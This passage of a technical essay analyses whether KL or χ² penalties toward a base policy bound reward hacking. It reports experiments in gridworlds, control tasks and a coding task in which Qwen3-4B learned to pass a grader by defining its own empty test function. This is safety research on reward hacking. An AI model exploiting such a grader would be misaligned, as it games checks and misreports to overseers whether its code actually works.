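The bound is close to the true gain throughout. It guarantees most of the gain near the true reward's peak at 0.135 nats, and it stops guaranteeing a gain before the true reward falls below its starting value. A developer who stopped optimizing where the guaranteed gain was largest would do so at about 0.16 nats, slightly past the true reward's peak.

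To do this, the developer would need to know ρ. If a sample of responses from the base policy contains no C, the estimated correlation is exactly 1, and the formula gives a penalty of zero.

The bound still holds when responses are rarer, but ρ becomes harder to estimate. Suppose the base policy gave C only once in a million tries. The correlation would be about 0.99996, and a policy that gave C 1% of the time would have a χ² divergence of about 100. The bound would then allow a true reward loss of 0.013, which is almost exactly what such a policy loses if it reduces the probabilities of A and B proportionally. This calculation needs ρ to be accurate to five decimal places, because rounding it to 1 would give a predicted gain instead of a loss.

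### Why the square root matters

A KL penalty of any strength allows some harmful steps away from the base policy, because the penalty shrinks with the square of the step's length while the gain in proxy reward shrinks only in proportion to the length. The square root of the χ² divergence also shrinks in proportion to the length, so a strong enough penalty on it can outweigh the gain from a harmful step of any length.

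The step from 50%, 30% and 20% to 48%, 32.1% and 19.9% raises the proxy by 0.001. The penalty that the bound prescribes for it is about 0.0021, so the penalised score falls. A step one tenth as long gains 0.0001 and costs about 0.00021. (For the full step, the bound allows a loss of 0.0011 in true reward, which matches the actual loss.)

The policies accepted under the penalty still include order reversals. With one prompt and a positive correlation, some small change always raises the penalised score. Changing each response's probability from π0(y) to π0(y) · (1 + t · w(y)), for a small t, raises the proxy by t standard deviations and gives √χ² = t. The true reward then rises by at least t · (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ standard deviations, or 0.40t when ρ is 0.69. Sufficiently similar policies also beat the base policy on the penalised score, so the accepted policies contain an open set, and Theorem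 1 of Skalse and colleagues applies to them. Unless the proxy and true rewards are equivalent, two of these policies form an order reversal, so the guarantee is weaker than unhackability, but both policies still have a higher true reward than the base policy.

### Correlation that comes from the prompts

With several prompts, the bound may not guarantee any improvement even when the correlation is positive. *Correlated Proxies* proves that, for every correlation between 0 and 1, there is a case where some policy improves both rewards but the bound guarantees no improvement for any policy. The constructions include starting states whose rewards the policy cannot affect.

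The same problem arises with language models because some prompts are easier than others. Suppose an easy prompt and a hard prompt are equally common, each has two responses, and the base policy gives each response probability 1/2.

| Prompt and response | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| easy, first | 1 | 0.8 |
| easy, second | 0.8 | 1 |
| hard, first | 0.2 | 0 |
| hard, second | 0 | 0.2 |

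The correlation is 0.88 because both rewards are higher on the easy prompt. On each prompt, however, the worse response has the higher proxy reward, so every change that raises the proxy reward lowers the true reward by the same amount. Always choosing the response with the higher proxy reward lowers the average true reward from 0.5 to 0.4. The high correlation is therefore misleading, although the bound still holds, since it allows a loss of up to 0.107.

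Subtracting from both rewards their average for each prompt under the base policy removes the problem. A policy cannot change which prompts it receives, so the subtraction does not change any ΔJ and the bound still holds. In the example, the correlation after subtraction is −1, which shows that the proxy is useless for this purpose.

### Why χ² instead of KL

The proof uses only the variance of h under the base policy, which is not enough information to bound the change in the average of h in terms of KL divergence. Suppose h is M on a fraction 1/M² of responses and nearly zero elsewhere, so that its variance is about 1 however large M is. Raising the total probability of those responses to 1/M raises the average of h by about 1. The KL divergence of this change is about 0.006 nats for M = 1,000 and approaches zero as M grows, as in the heavy-tailed examples, while the χ² divergence stays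 at about 1.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan explain the difference using the log-ratio between the new and old probabilities. The penalty for a large log-ratio grows linearly under KL and exponentially under χ². The order-2 Rényi divergence, which Zhang and colleagues tested for similar reasons, equals log(1 + χ²), so bounding one also bounds the other.

The stronger χ² penalty makes the guarantee run out quickly. Ziegler and colleagues trained policies 6 to 10 nats from the base policy. At 6 nats, √χ² is at least 20, because χ² is always at least e^KL − 1. With a correlation of 0.9, the proxy reward would then have to rise by at least 8.7 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any gain in true reward. If proxy scores are roughly normal under the base policy, the guarantee on the KL-optimal path ends at about 1.4 nats for a correlation of 0.9 and about 2.8 nats for 0.99. The true reward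 may well keep rising after that, but the correlation doesn't guarantee it.

### Why visit counts instead of actions

*Correlated Proxies* also recommends measuring the divergence between visit counts, because small changes in an agent's actions can add up to large changes in where it ends up. In a simulation of insulin treatment, one policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

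The paper proves that this weakness is general. For any correlation below 1 and any penalty based on the average divergence between action probabilities at each step, there is an environment where a policy improves the penalised score but earns less true reward than the base policy. The proof covers KL, χ² and all the other divergences in their family, scaled by any increasing function.

The construction uses an agent that can move from a good state to a bad one but can't return. Suppose γ is 0.99, and the probability of this move per step is 1% under the base policy and 2% under a new policy. The share of discounted time in the bad state rises from 50% to 66%, while the average KL divergence between the action probabilities is only 0.0013 nats per step. The KL divergence between the normalised visit counts is about 0.058 nats, more than 40 times as large.

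Averaging over steps causes the failure. The discounted divergences sum to 0.13 nats, and by the same chain rule that applies to tokens, this sum is never smaller than the divergence between the visit counts. A limit on the KL divergence of a whole response bounds a sum of this kind, so the result is not evidence against such limits.

For a language model that writes one response to each prompt, computing the divergence over actions or over visit counts gives the same result. If the whole response is one action, the two divergences are equal for KL, χ² and the rest of the family. If each token is an action, they are still equal for KL, provided one sums the discounted divergences over the tokens. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan expect the two to differ as developers train models on long conversations and tool use.

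### Five environments

The same researchers compared these penalties in five settings where optimising the proxy without a penalty leads to hacking.

- In traffic control, the rewards are those described above.
- In pandemic policy, an agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions.
- In glucose control, the true reward measures the patient's health risk, and the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin.
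- In the chat task, a model with 1.4 billion parameters learns from a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.
- In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered.

Visit counts are hard to calculate directly, so the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and used its output to estimate the divergence. They ran each setting with five random seeds. For each kind of penalty, the table gives the median true reward at the best penalty strength.

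| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

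The χ² penalty on visit counts improved on the base policy in every task, so a hackable proxy can still support useful learning near a base policy. The penalty recovered about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and glucose control, but about 11% in the pandemic task, where the best penalty of any kind recovered about 21%. The best lockdown policies may lie far from anything in the base policy, which imitates a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies.

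"Best penalty strength" means best by the true reward, which a developer could not normally measure, so it matters how sensitive each method is to the choice of strength. In traffic control with a KL penalty on actions, a coefficient of 0.00025 gave a median of −1,330. A coefficient of 0.0001 was too weak to prevent hacking and gave about −45,700. A coefficient of 0.01 prevented most of the learning and gave −2,110, close to the base policy's −2,280. In the chat task, the χ² penalty beat the base policy over a 100-fold range of coefficients, and the KL penalty did so over a roughly threefold range.

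The chat gains were modest. When GPT-4o-mini compared their responses, the χ² model beat the base model a median of 52.8% of the time, with all five seeds between 52% and 54%. The KL model's median was 51.5%, but one seed had hacked the proxy and won only 11.9% of the time.

These results do not demonstrate the guarantee. In the traffic, glucose and tomato environments, the best coefficient for the χ² penalty on visit counts was one fifth of σ_proxy, which is the value the bound prescribes for a correlation of about 0.98. If the real correlations were lower, the best runs used a weaker penalty than the guarantee requires, so their success is an empirical finding that the guarantee does not cover.

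### Whether any penalty selects the intended policy

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) asked whether the same kind of penalty could, at any strength, rank the policy that a designer wants above both the safe starting policy and the hacking policy.

They trained three policies for each of four gridworlds. The Frozen policy learned in a version of the world without the exploit and then stopped learning. The Hacking policy learned from the proxy reward, and the Oracle policy from the true reward. The researchers scored each policy by its proxy reward minus a penalty, which was λ times the divergence (KL or √χ²) of its visit counts from Frozen's. For each of 10 seeds, they checked whether Oracle scored highest for some positive λ.

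When Hacking is further from Frozen than Oracle is, λ must satisfy two conditions. It must be small enough for Oracle to beat Frozen and large enough for Oracle to beat Hacking. With J for proxy reward and D for divergence from Frozen, these are

λ < (J_Oracle − J_Frozen) / D_Oracle and λ > (J_Hacking − J_Oracle) / (D_Hacking − D_Oracle).

The paper prints the second inequality backwards, which would also invalidate the results if the calculation used it that way. Some λ meets both conditions exactly when Oracle gains more proxy reward over Frozen, per unit of divergence, than Hacking does. Suppose the proxy rewards of Frozen, Oracle and Hacking are 1, 3 and 10, and Oracle's divergence is 2. If Hacking's divergence is 20, any λ between 0.39 and 1 works. If Hacking's divergence is 4, no λ works, because it would have to be both below 1 and above 3.5.

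Each percentage below is the share of seeds for which some λ worked. The random policies were either softmax, which gives higher-valued actions more probability, or ε-greedy, which takes a random action 5% of the time and the best action otherwise.

| Policies and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| softmax, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
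| softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, no regularization strength worked for any seed. Each diamond adds 1 to the reward per step and each rock subtracts 1, but a switch changes the proxy reward for each rock to 10. A hack with a proxy reward this large can easily gain more per unit of divergence than the intended behaviour does.

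Opryshko and colleagues did not train any policy with the penalty. Such training might find a fourth policy that improves on Frozen without matching Oracle, and the bound guarantees no more than that. But their test shows that a ball small enough to exclude the hack can also exclude the intended policy. The two tomato experiments are consistent with this. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan trained their base policy on the true reward and added random actions 10% of the time, so the intended behaviour was close by, and the penalty worked well. Frozen was trained in a modified world, and Opryshko and colleagues report that such policies transfer only imperfectly to the full one.

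### Hacking and accuracy in a coding task

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found a similar trade-off in a language model. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems. The grader ran a test function that the model could define, and gave full reward if the function finished without an error, so an empty test earned as much as a correct solution. The researchers measured accuracy with proper tests, and counted a response as hacking if it defined its own passing test but gave a wrong solution.

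They trained under one system prompt, which told the model to act as a programmer, and evaluated under four, including one that forbade hacking.

| Training method | Accuracy across the four prompts | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 37.3% to 43.3% | 0% |
| no KL penalty | 43.3% to 45.4% | 41.8% to 54.7% |
| ordinary KL penalty | 38.9% to 42.0% | 0% |
| KL penalty under the default prompt | 42.7% to 45.1% | 0% to 0.2% |

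The ordinary KL penalty eliminated hacking but left accuracy within 3 points of the base model under every prompt. Averaged over the four prompts, training raised accuracy by about 4.5 points without a penalty and about 0.8 points with this one. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, which was as much as 6 points, so the penalty's effect on hacking is much clearer than its effect on accuracy.

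*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* also argues that the KL penalty slows training and limits how much a policy can learn. It notes that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards.

In principle, training could prevent this hack without losing so much accuracy. The empty test and a correct solution receive the same reward, and responses with equal rewards keep their original proportions along the KL-optimal path. If the base model solved a problem once in ten tries and hacked it once in a million, the hack would stay 100,000 times rarer than a correct solution all along the path. Training with the ordinary penalty evidently did not get far along that path.

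The last row of the table comes from what Zhao and colleagues call persona-preserving regularisation. The model still learns to program under the programmer prompt, but the KL penalty applies to its responses under the default prompt, which has no added instructions. Training under one prompt often changes behaviour under others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that preserving the default behaviour makes the model less likely to try the hack, so training has fewer chances to reinforce it. The method kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy.

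This penalty doesn't limit how far the policy can move under the programmer prompt. If the policy were a table with separate probabilities for each prompt, the penalty would have no effect under that prompt. It works because a neural network uses the same weights for both prompts, so its success depends on how thin the set of representable policies is. Neither the correlation bound nor Pinsker's inequality limits hacking under the training prompt in this case.

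Zhao and colleagues also tried the method in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns directly from examples of reward hacking. For Qwen3-4B, the penalty cut hacking under other prompts from about 70% to 11%, but under the training prompt the rate was 74% with the penalty and 69% without it. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern. The evidence that the method can prevent hacking under the training prompt therefore comes only from the reinforcement learning runs, which used one 4-billion-parameter model and one kind of exploit.
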